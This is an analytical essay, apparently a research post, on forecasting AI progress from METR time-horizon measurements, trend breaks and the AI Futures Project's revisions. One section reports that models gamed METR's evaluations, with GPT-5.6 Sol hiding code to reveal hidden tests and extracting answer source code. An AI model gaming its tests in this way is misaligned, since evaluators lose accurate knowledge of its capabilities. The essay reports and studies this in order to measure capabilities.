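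Kwa's alternative, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. In the model, better AI automates a larger fraction of AI research and people concentrate on the rest, which speeds up the next improvement. Kwa left out superexponential growth in capability, but the median simulation still reached 99% automation in 2032. The date depends mostly on how quickly further software improvements get harder to find and how much better AI must become to automate more of the research.

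This suggests that a forecast of very capable AI in the early 2030s doesn't have to assume superexponential growth in the time horizon. Kwa's model isn't independent confirmation, because Kwa based it on the AI Futures Model and describes its parameter values as educated guesses. Nobody can test it properly against past data either, since AI automated very little AI research before 2025. But it has eight parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33, so a reader can see which guesses produce the date.

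### When the curves would separate

The most direct evidence would be several successive doublings, each faster than the last. If d is 0.92 and the first doubling takes 4.3 months, the fifth takes 3.1 months. That difference of about five weeks is hard to detect when a single horizon estimate can be off by a whole doubling.

Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, this superexponential curve gets one doubling ahead of the exponential after about 20 months, in late 2027. One measurement with a standard error of half a doubling would then give a likelihood ratio of about 7. Both curves will have passed the one-month threshold by then, less than two months apart. For a threshold of 125 years, the measurement would come about 17 months before the crossing if growth is superexponential and more than three years before it if growth is exponential.

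A stronger acceleration would show up sooner but leave less warning. With d at 0.8, the curves are one doubling apart after about a year, and the superexponential one reaches 125 years about eight months later. A late acceleration could leave even less warning. If growth stays exponential until the horizon is one work-year and d is 0.8 from then on, the evidence comes only about five months before the threshold.

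Even these figures depend on having a test that can measure such long horizons. In the example with d at 0.92, the curves separate when horizons are between two and four months of work, over 20 times METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements on its old tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows METR's rule and leaves models with horizons above 16 hours out of its trend lines. This is sensible for estimating the current growth rate, but it excludes the models that could show a change in that rate.

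Forecasters could look for the steepening earlier by giving today's models much longer tasks. If difficulty keeps rising with length as it has so far, a model with a 12-hour horizon should succeed on about 9% of one-month tasks. If one-month tasks are hardly harder than one-week tasks, as the argument about skills implies, its success rate should be well above that, perhaps 25%. On 50 such tasks, the model would succeed about five times in the first case and about twelve in the second. Such a test would be hard to run because having a skilled person do each task once would take more than four years of work.

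## Whether new data points measure the same thing as the old ones

Fitting a trend line assumes that every point was measured with the same test and that the same process was driving progress throughout. If either changes, the number of points can greatly overstate how informative a longer record is. METR has revised its test as models became too capable for it, and over the same years AI companies have changed how they train models. METR has also always had few tasks near the top of its range, because month-long tasks are so expensive to write and time.

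### A revised test and a faster trend

In January 2026, METR replaced its original set of 170 tasks with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, mostly to fix tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. It then remeasured 14 of its 33 models.

The revision shortened the horizons of older models and lengthened those of newer ones. The horizons of two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of o3 and GPT-5 rose by 29% and 55%. Between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by 5.7 doublings on the old suite and 6.5 on the new one. The revision therefore added 0.8 doublings to the measured growth over a period that had already ended.

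The table shows METR's doubling times by suite and by the first year included in the fit, with 95% intervals where METR gives them. The last column uses the revised figures to extrapolate from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon to one month of work.

| Models included | Original suite | Revised suite | Months to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 25 |
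| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 16 |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 11 |

The estimated doubling time depends more on the years included in the fit than on the task suite. Using the new tasks shortens the recent doubling times by about a fifth, whereas starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2019 more than halves the doubling time on the new suite.

The unchanged figure of 196 days is limited evidence that the new measurements match the old ones, because both fits used the same horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Rerunning those models would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, so METR reused their old horizons. These three points have a lot of influence on the slope because they are so far from the rest.

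The recent figure, however, may have changed more than its interval suggests. The new estimate of 131 days is just inside the old interval, but METR notes that the interval shows how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks. METR's explanation is that the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the new suite measures a slightly different trend.

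Future revisions could have the same effect. In his January note for METR, Kwa wrote that METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years, and he acknowledged that this could bias the selection. If METR tends to pick the kinds of task that AI companies are about to master, each new suite will make the next generation of models look more capable than it is.

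Very short windows are of little use on any task suite. After METR added two models in February 2026, Akimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, gave a doubling time of 123 days for models since 2023 and calculated one of 45.5 days for the latest six months. If the six-month window contains four models, each with the same standard error as Claude Opus 4.6 (0.9 doublings), the 95% range for the doubling time is about 26 to 190 days, which nearly includes the long-run rate.

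### Seven years of data or two

Forecasters who use only recent models avoid averaging in an outdated growth rate, but they discard most of the data. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the growth rate changed.

Suppose the record is S years long, the trend may have broken s years before its end, and shocks accumulate with a typical yearly size of K doublings. Call the change in yearly growth at the break δ. The average over the last s years has a variance of K²/s and no bias. The average over the whole record has a smaller variance, K²/S, but it misses the current rate by δ(S − s)/S. The recent average has the lower expected squared error if

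δ > K × √(S / (s(S − s)))

The right-hand side is also the standard error of the difference between the two periods' growth rates, so the rule is to use the recent window once the rates differ by more than one standard error.

For a seven-year record with a break two years ago, this requires a change of at least 0.84K. The horizon grew by about 1.6 doublings a year from GPT-2 to the GPT-4 of March 2023, and has grown by about 4.1 a year since 2024, a difference of 2.5. Even if K is 1.4 doublings, the top of the range suggested by Farmer and Lafond's data on technology costs, the required change is only about 1.2. The recent window therefore seems the better choice.

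This calculation slightly favors the recent window, because forecasters picked 2024 after seeing the data. A line with a bend can always fit at least as well as a straight one, and searching for the best place to put the bend tends to exaggerate its size. A stricter rule of two standard errors would require a change of 2.3 doublings a year with the same K, which the 2024 break barely meets.

Discarding the data from before a real break makes the forecast less certain, but not by much if the threshold is near, because most of the remaining error then comes from future shocks. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula, cutting the record from seven years to two raises the typical forecast error by 19% for a threshold 16 months away and by about 43% for one five years away.

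### Too few hard tasks

Another weakness of the recent window is that its newest points are the hardest to measure. METR more than doubled its number of tasks of at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, which lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But only five of the 31 tasks have human timings, down from six before, and METR estimated the length of the other 26. Very few tasks take more than 16 hours, and none takes more than 30.

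In March 2026 METR examined how much its estimates depend on the method of analysis. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive model because it was closest to the limit of the suite:

| Analysis | Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Use the same slope β for every model | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
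| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The 9-hour figure looks paradoxical because better results on short tasks lower the horizon. Under the standard curve, a strong model has an almost 100% chance of succeeding at very easy tasks. When the model occasionally fails one, the fitted curve becomes shallower and falls to 50% at a longer task length. Because there are almost no very long tasks to pull the other end of the curve down, a few careless mistakes on short tasks can add hours to the horizon.

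METR tested each method by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and checking how well the method predicted the missing results. The version with a common slope did best.

A few tasks can change the result a lot. The drop when only private tasks are counted comes almost entirely from leaving out RE-Bench, a set of five public machine learning tasks. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is good at this kind of optimisation problem, in which case leaving the tasks out is no more correct than keeping them in.

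Errors in task length are more worrying, because they can make the trend look faster than it is. METR found that 80% of individual human timings were within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of its own estimates were within a factor of four. With errors this large, the tasks listed as longest are likely to be there partly because someone overestimated their length. Weak models fail these tasks whatever the true length, so the error barely affects their measured horizons. METR found no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5.

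An error that appears only in the latest points can easily look like acceleration. The standard estimates imply that the time horizon doubled about every 97 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6. Correcting Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes lengthens the doubling time to 118 days. However, METR is very unsure about this correction and can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60% in the horizon.

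Other errors may have the opposite effect. The standard method ignores people who tried a task and failed, and ErnestScribbler found that including them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Stronger testers may also have attempted the harder tasks. Their fast times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, so METR would be understating recent growth. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

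All these alternatives for Claude Opus 4.6 fall inside its published interval or almost exactly on its lower edge, which is a reason to take the interval more seriously than the figure of 12 hours. Lee reports that David Rein of METR asked people to do the same when the estimate came out, calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

The next record-setting model was even harder to measure. In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55, which implies a standard error of about 0.7 doublings. Starting from 12 hours, three months of growth would give a horizon of about 17 hours if it doubled every 196 days and 24 hours if it doubled every 89. Even a measurement that exactly matched one of these predictions would have favored it over the other by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. The new point raised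 the lower limit on what AI could do but gave very little evidence about how fast the horizon was growing.

### When cheating changes the answer

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended mainly on a scoring rule. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code describing the expected answer.

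METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

The lowest and highest figures differ by at least 4.6 doublings, which is more than the 3.8 doublings between Claude Opus 4.6 and the one-month threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly behind a model released in February under one rule and already past the threshold under another.

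None of the rules measures how often the model would have succeeded honestly, which is what a forecaster wants to know. Scoring a gamed run as a failure treats that chance as zero, and scoring it as a success treats it as certain. The problem also seems to be growing. Smith, in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives figures of 5.7 and 13 hours for an earlier OpenAI model, a gap of only 1.2 doublings.

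METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to judge one model's risks, but because the judgement relies on the trend, it can't also test the trend. If forecasters discount a surprising point because it is far from the trend line, the line will seem to predict well.

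Missing points can cause a similar problem. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR says its capacity is limited and it publishes only estimates it can stand behind. As models become too capable for the test, that standard is likely to exclude the most capable ones more often.

The new tasks in METR's November update were meant to help, but Kinniment and colleagues note in its title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some of the new results aren't on the same scale as the old ones. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff rated the results against a quality bar. According to Newsroom America, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. That progress can't be converted into doublings. To connect a new suite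 to the old record, METR has to run some of the same models on both sets of tasks, as it did with 14 models in January. Old models that score zero on the new tasks and new models that solve nearly all the old ones can't provide this connection.

### Why growth sped up in 2024

Problems with the test probably don't explain all of the faster growth since 2024. Leading models passed through much of Fithian's easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that year, which would have made steady improvement look like a spurt. But the horizon kept growing quickly afterwards, doubling about every 102 days between OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 (40 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours).

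Other tests also show a speed-up. Epoch AI found one in three of the four measures of AI capability it examined. It began around the time companies made several changes to how they built and used models. They made heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to success. They also trained models to write out their reasoning before answering, and spent more computing power on each answer. These changes happened within a few months of one another, so their effects are hard to separate.

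A single straight line best fit the fourth measure, which used the machine learning test WeirdML V2. Models in this test get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on working under such limits. If so, the faster trend may apply mainly to work that resembles the training. METR's tasks resemble it, since most are self-contained software problems that a computer can score. The speed-up on METR's curve could therefore be real but a poor guide to work that is less self-contained or harder to score.

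The cause also affects how long the faster growth should last. Reinforcement learning used little computing power at first, so companies could scale it up very quickly. Once it uses about as much as the initial training, it can only grow as fast as total computing power does. Growth in the horizon might then return to roughly its old rate. In that case a forecaster should start from the latest horizon but use the older, slower growth rate, which puts the one-month threshold 25 months after Claude Opus 4.6 instead of 11.

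### One break or two

The trend may have broken again in late 2025. METR's study of Anthropic used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the company's models have improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI's help with research.

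The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers another explanation, that each company may have sped up once, when large-scale reinforcement learning began to produce results for it. On Epoch AI's public index, the 2024 acceleration was mainly at OpenAI, which then led the field for a while. Anthropic's models show no acceleration in 2024 but a similar one, about twofold, in late 2025. The two speedups have not compounded to make the industry's best models improve four times as fast as before.

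A chart of the best model at each date hides this, because it switches from one company's record to another's whenever the lead changes. Two breaks in such a chart can reflect the same event happening at two companies. This affects the forecast because, under Sevilla and Erdil's rule, each past break makes another one more likely.

If AI assistance is the main cause, growth should keep getting faster as the assistants improve, whereas if reinforcement learning arrived late at Anthropic, the growth rate should stay roughly constant after the break. The year of data since October 2025 is probably too short to tell which explanation is right. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart of the Anthropic index in several ways and found that a jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fit the data quite well.

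### A sharper break in pretraining loss

The sharpest recent break is in a different measure. In *pretraining*, a model learns from a huge collection of documents to predict the next piece of text (a token). The *loss* measures how bad those predictions are. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on text the company had kept out of training, or perplexities of 2.7 and 2.5.

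Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

That ratio is large partly because the earlier period was so slow. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. But from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the loss had fallen by 0.08 in about a year at most. The rate since February 2026 is no more than about twice as fast. Two models are a weak basis for a trend, but the comparison suggests that the long pause needs explaining as much as the recent fall.

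gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains them together. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI itself credits mainly long-term investment in research and computing power, and automation only in part.

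If gw is right, the steep line partly reflects a backlog clearing, and an average that includes the pause predicts future progress better. OpenAI had a model with a loss of about 0.76 in 2026, down from GPT-4's 0.91. The loss fell by an average of 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about twice the rate before the break but less than a third of the rate after it.

The measurement may also have changed. After GPT-4, OpenAI switched to a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and thezvi mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are usually harder to predict, so an uncorrected switch could hide some of the progress after GPT-4 and make the later fall look more sudden. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

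Even if the break is entirely real, the loss can't replace the missing points on METR's curve. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to about six hours, or nearly seven doublings, while the loss hardly changed. Most of that progress must have come from later stages of training, which the loss leaves out, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) emphasises. A sevenfold change in how fast the loss falls therefore doesn't imply the same change in how fast the horizon grows.

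The break casts doubt on extending the horizon's recent doubling time. If the recent growth came mostly from reinforcement learning, and better pretraining now adds to it, the 89-day estimate could be too long. If the gains from reinforcement learning are shrinking at the same time, the two changes could cancel out. The horizons from 2024 and 2025 can't show which is happening, because companies produced those models under the earlier conditions. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has published that company's loss curve too. Forecasters can use it to test gw's account, since a backlog at OpenAI would not make Anthropic's curve bend in the same month.

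### How many points are really independent

Even without a break, twenty new models provide fewer than twenty independent pieces of evidence, because METR tests them on the same tasks. Those tasks come from only about 80 families of similar problems. If METR has misjudged the length of a 12-hour task, the error affects every model strong enough to have a chance at it.

Kwa notes that such correlation makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise, because part of the error cancels out. This works best for models with similar horizons and doesn't work for comparing recent models with GPT-4, whose horizon never depended on the 12-hour tasks. The shared error therefore distorts the trend's slope, and testing more new models on the same tasks will repeat the error.

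Related models also share strengths and weaknesses. In Anthropic's data, dprkay noticed that two unreleased models had the same dates as public ones, and took them to be different versions of the same pretrained models. The unreleased models differed from their public counterparts by 1.6 or 1.7 points on the index, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate, so they are nearly repeat measurements even though they appear as extra points on the chart.

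If the errors of n models have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.2, twenty models are worth about four. With 0.5, they are worth about two. In the earlier example of a six-year record, one more year with twenty independent releases cut the standard error of the growth rate from 0.10 to 0.05 doublings a year. With these correlations, the same twenty releases would cut it only to about 0.07 or 0.08, and the second figure is no better than two independent releases would have achieved. A few well-timed tasks of 20 or 50 hours would probably improve the forecast more than another dozen models tested on the old ones.

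## Whether a forecast should narrow as data come in

Even a model tested on a saturated suite provides some new information, but a forecast can still become less certain as data come in. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's post about its December 2025 model, a reader asked whether the data from 2026 would reduce the uncertainty about when an Automated Coder arrives, and typically by how much. One of the forecasters replied that the uncertainty should fall in expectation, "or else we're messing something up", but that it could easily rise. The group would probably become slightly more confident if progress looked fast or roughly as expected, but might become less confident if it looked slow.

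The answer is right on both counts, and the claim about the average follows from a theorem.

### Why uncertainty falls on average

Let T be the date when the curve crosses the threshold, and let D be the data the forecaster will have a year from now. The variance of T, which is the square of its standard deviation, equals E[T²] − E[T]², where E stands for the average over everything the forecaster thinks possible. The same holds once the data are in, so

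E[T² | D] = Var(T | D) + E[T | D]²

Now average both sides over all the data that might come in, and subtract E[T]². The result is the *law of total variance*:

Var(T) = E[Var(T | D)] + Var(E[T | D])

The left side is today's uncertainty. On the right, the first term is the uncertainty that will remain on average, and the second measures how far the data will move the expected date. The second term is a variance and can't be negative, so the remaining uncertainty is on average no greater than today's. The two are equal only if no possible data would move the expected date.

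The law of total variance gives an estimate of how much a forecast should narrow. Suppose the standard deviation is 4 years and a year of data typically moves the expected date by 1.5 years. The variance should then fall on average from 16 to 13.75, a standard deviation of about 3.7 years. To halve the standard deviation, the data would have to move the expected date by about 3.5 years. A forecast can therefore move a lot from year to year and still hardly narrow.

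### How good data can widen a forecast

The law describes an average, and some results will leave the forecaster less certain. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to a fast world, where the threshold is 2 years away with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a 20% chance to a slow world, where it is 10 years away with a standard deviation of 4. The expected date is 3.6 years away. The average variance within the two worlds is

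0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 4² = 3.4

and the distance between the worlds adds

0.8 × (2 − 3.6)² + 0.2 × (10 − 3.6)² = 10.2

The total is 13.6, or a standard deviation of 3.7 years.

Suppose the forecaster learns from the data which world is real. If it is the fast world, the standard deviation drops to 0.5 years. If it is the slow one, the standard deviation rises to 4.0 years, even though the forecaster has learned something important. On average, the variance falls to 3.4, a quarter of what it was.

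According to the AI Futures Project's forecaster, later dates tend to be less certain because computing power and the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly in later years. When growth is slower, the same uncertainty about capability covers a longer span of time.

Forecasters usually publish percentiles instead of variances. Unlike the variance, an 80% interval can widen on average as data come in, even if the forecaster makes no mistake. If the forecaster gives the fast world a 95% probability, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is only 1.4 years wide, because almost all of the slow world lies beyond the 90th. Once the data show which world is the real one, the range will be either 1.3 or 10.3 years wide, with an average of 1.7 years.

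The variance of the date is also useless if the curve might never reach the threshold. But the law still applies to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the curve will reach the threshold before 2030.

### Revisions a forecaster can see coming

A forecaster can expect the uncertainty to fall, but shouldn't expect the forecast to move in a particular direction. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AI crosses the threshold before 2030, and expects next year's data to raise it to 60% on average. Then they already have reason to say 60% today. In general, next year's probability, averaged over all possible data, must equal this year's.

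The expected date follows the same rule, but the median follows it only roughly. In the 80/20 example, the median is about 2.1 years away. New data will probably bring it forward slightly, to 2.0 years, but might push it back to 10. The forecaster has no reason to move the forecast now just because the first change is more likely, since the second would be much larger. The probability of a crossing before today's median, currently 50%, should stay the same on average.

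Daniel Kokotajlo seems to have broken this rule in December 2025. He wrote in the AI Futures Project's post that he had private information pointing towards somewhat earlier dates. He planned to revisit the question in one to three months and expected to move his forecast earlier, but he left his median unchanged. In April 2026 he moved it more than a year earlier. Some of that change came from public data he could not have known about in December, but his December forecast should have included whatever part he already expected.

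### When nothing has happened yet

Each day without an Automated Coder is also evidence. If F(x) is the chance a forecaster originally gave to a crossing by date x, and date t arrives without one, the chance of a crossing by x becomes

(F(x) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

A forecast always moves later when time passes without the predicted event, though often not by much. Kokotajlo's December forecast gave a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026. If the year ends without it and he learns nothing else, the chance of it happening by his old median date falls from 50% to 45%.

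In the two-world example, the probability of the fast world is still 80% after one year without a crossing. It falls to 67% after two years and 9% after three. By then the expected date is 6.7 years away, compared with 3.6 at the start, and the standard deviation has risen to 4.0 years. The forecaster learns much more from the third year than from the first because the fast world's predicted date has passed by the end of the third.

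A forecaster who follows a capability curve learns even less from each year that passes without an Automated Coder. If the measured time horizon is 12 hours, the forecaster already knows that AI hasn't reached a one-month horizon. The absence of an Automated Coder is informative mainly when the forecaster doesn't know what time horizon an Automated Coder requires.

Suppose a forecaster thinks an Automated Coder is equally likely to require a time horizon of one month, one work-year or ten work-years. Starting from 12 hours and doubling every 131 days, the horizon would reach those thresholds in about 16, 32 and 46 months, so the expected date is 31 months away. If the horizon reaches one month on schedule but no Automated Coder appears, the forecaster has to rule out the lowest threshold. The expected date then slips by almost eight months, to 39 months after the start, even though the horizon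 grew as predicted.

### What moved the AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project explains its forecast revisions, so readers can separate new data from changes to the model. When it published AI 2027 in April 2025, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, forecasters who helped write it, had medians later than the scenario. Kokotajlo's was 2028 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The group later changed the milestone it emphasised. A Superhuman AI Researcher is, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

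| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | around the end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The December 2025 revision came mostly from changes to the model. With Lifland's parameters, a milestone slightly stronger than the Automated Coder moved five years later, from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed about two years of the delay to a smaller speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated, partly because the old model had a bug and partly because it had ignored how software improvements get harder to find. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did counting the computing power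 that experiments need. Updated parameters added the last year, including 0.6 years because 80% horizons had grown more slowly than the group predicted.

So the clearest contribution from new data was 0.6 years out of five. The law of total variance doesn't cover the rest, because it assumes that the forecaster's distribution already allows for every model they might later adopt. A forecaster who finds a bug learns that their old interval left out a source of error, but learns nothing new about AI.

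Lifland had made some allowance for possible mistakes in the old model. In April 2025 its median was December 2028, but he put his own at 2030, and later said he was glad he did. In December he made a similar adjustment to the new model's median, moving it from late 2030 to mid-2032. Kokotajlo instead widened his distribution in both directions.

The April 2026 revisions relied more on data. The AI Futures Project cited new measurements of Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the faster trend on METR's revised test. Lifland shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5. But Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold after seeing Claude Opus 4.6, and that part of his revision was a judgement about what coding requires, not a measurement.

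*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared events with the group's own scenario and found that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and how it combined them. Some of that rise could reflect a change of method, because the group had dropped older predictions from the comparison. A forecaster who attributes the whole rise to faster AI progress may be counting a new set of measures as new data.

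### Three methods with the same answer

The August update moved the dates only slightly earlier, but the AI Futures Project said it was "somewhat more confident". It now had three ways to estimate how much capability an Automated Coder needs: METR's time horizons, coding uplift and AI company revenue. The revenue method assumes that a leading company's annual revenue grows exponentially with its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guess how much revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo had guessed the parameters before working out the dates, and he took the agreement as some reason for more confidence.

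How much more confidence was justified depends on how far the methods can be wrong independently. They can be to some extent, since a change in how much companies charge would distort the revenue method without affecting METR's tests. But the methods differ only in how they set the capability an Automated Coder needs, and the group then puts each answer into the same model of computing power, research staff and automation. The same people also chose the parameters for all three methods. They acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had looked at results from a simplified uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

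If three methods each have a standard error of two years and their errors are independent, their average has a standard error of about 1.2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is about 1.9 years, hardly better than one method alone. Comparing the three estimates can't show which case applies, because an error they all share doesn't change the differences between them.

Very close agreement between forecasting methods can be a warning sign. Three methods with independent errors of two years each would land within six months of one another only about 2% of the time. When methods this uncertain agree that closely, they probably share a source of error, or each is more accurate than its stated error implies.

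The gain is also limited because the group combined the methods in a weighted mixture, drawing some simulations from each. By the law of total variance, the variance of a mixture is the average variance within the methods plus the variance between their means. Agreement removes only the second part, so the mixture is about as wide as a typical single method. The forecast is narrower than if the methods had disagreed, but adding methods that agree doesn't make it narrower than before unless the new methods are more precise.

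The other forecasters were more cautious. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. The group also decided that its future forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This assumption excludes delays from causes such as regulation, so it can make a forecast earlier and narrower without new evidence.

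### An observation with odds of less than 4%

Three months later, METR's study of Anthropic contradicted a part of the model that all three methods shared. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from the study, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts, which used Kokotajlo's parameters, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

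One method kept the old model but discarded every simulation that didn't match the new estimate. In the remaining simulations, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the date later, because that implied slower growth since then. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

Discarding simulations in this way is a valid way to update if the model is right and the measurement is exact, but neither seems safe to assume here. METR's range for the overall acceleration was 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Suppose that range is a 90% interval and that the true speed-up from AI is either 1.2 or 1.7. METR's estimate then favours 1.7 by a likelihood ratio of about 4, so a forecaster who initially gave 1.7 a 4% probability should raise it to only about 15%.

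The group revised its forecast by much more than that. It had other evidence, but a revision this large mainly makes sense if the forecasters no longer trusted the model's 4%. Distrusting it was probably reasonable, because a result that is very unlikely under a model is evidence against the model as well as evidence about the world. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but could not reach a strong conclusion.

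The blogger thezvi thought many of the people who revised their forecasts in November were making up for earlier failures to update, since the companies had been describing this acceleration for months. thezvi also noted that six weeks before METR's study came out, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in a report on Claude Opus 5.5, whereas Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Outsiders had some reason to discount a company's claims about its own progress. But if they expected an independent study to confirm those claims, they should have made most of the revision to their forecasts before it appeared.

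### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Forecasts of the time horizon on a particular date are easier to check than forecasts of automation. In late 2025, when the longest horizon METR had published was 2 hours 42 minutes, about a dozen METR staff predicted in a rough poll how long it would be at the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. If the logarithm of the horizon is normally distributed, these averages imply a median of about 22 hours and an 80% interval from 9 to 52 hours.

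That median was well above METR's long-run trend, which would have given about 10 hours. The staff also saw only about a 60% chance that METR could report a comparable figure, so they partly foresaw the shortage of hard tasks.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, made the 24-hour forecast given in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) explains that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she went slightly higher because recent growth might be faster. Weeks later, after METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, she raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

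If the logarithm of the horizon followed a normal distribution with January's percentiles, the January forecast gave only about a 1% chance to a horizon above 100 hours. The new measurement alone doesn't justify such a large revision. Starting from 12 hours in February, the horizon would reach about 38 hours by the end of December with a doubling time of 196 days, about 67 hours with 131 days, and about 150 hours with 89 days. A guess above 100 hours therefore requires roughly METR's fastest doubling time.

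Cotra had further reasons. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and AI agents had completed some precisely specified projects that would take people weeks or months. She also suspected that long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks. If AIs could divide them up among themselves, an agent that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. She therefore found it very hard to set an upper limit on what AI could do by December. Fast progress had made Cotra less certain about how capable AI would be on a given date, whereas the AI Futures Project's forecaster expected it to make the date when AI reached a given level slightly more certain. Both can be right, because each doubling takes less time on a steeper curve, so more doublings fit into the same period.

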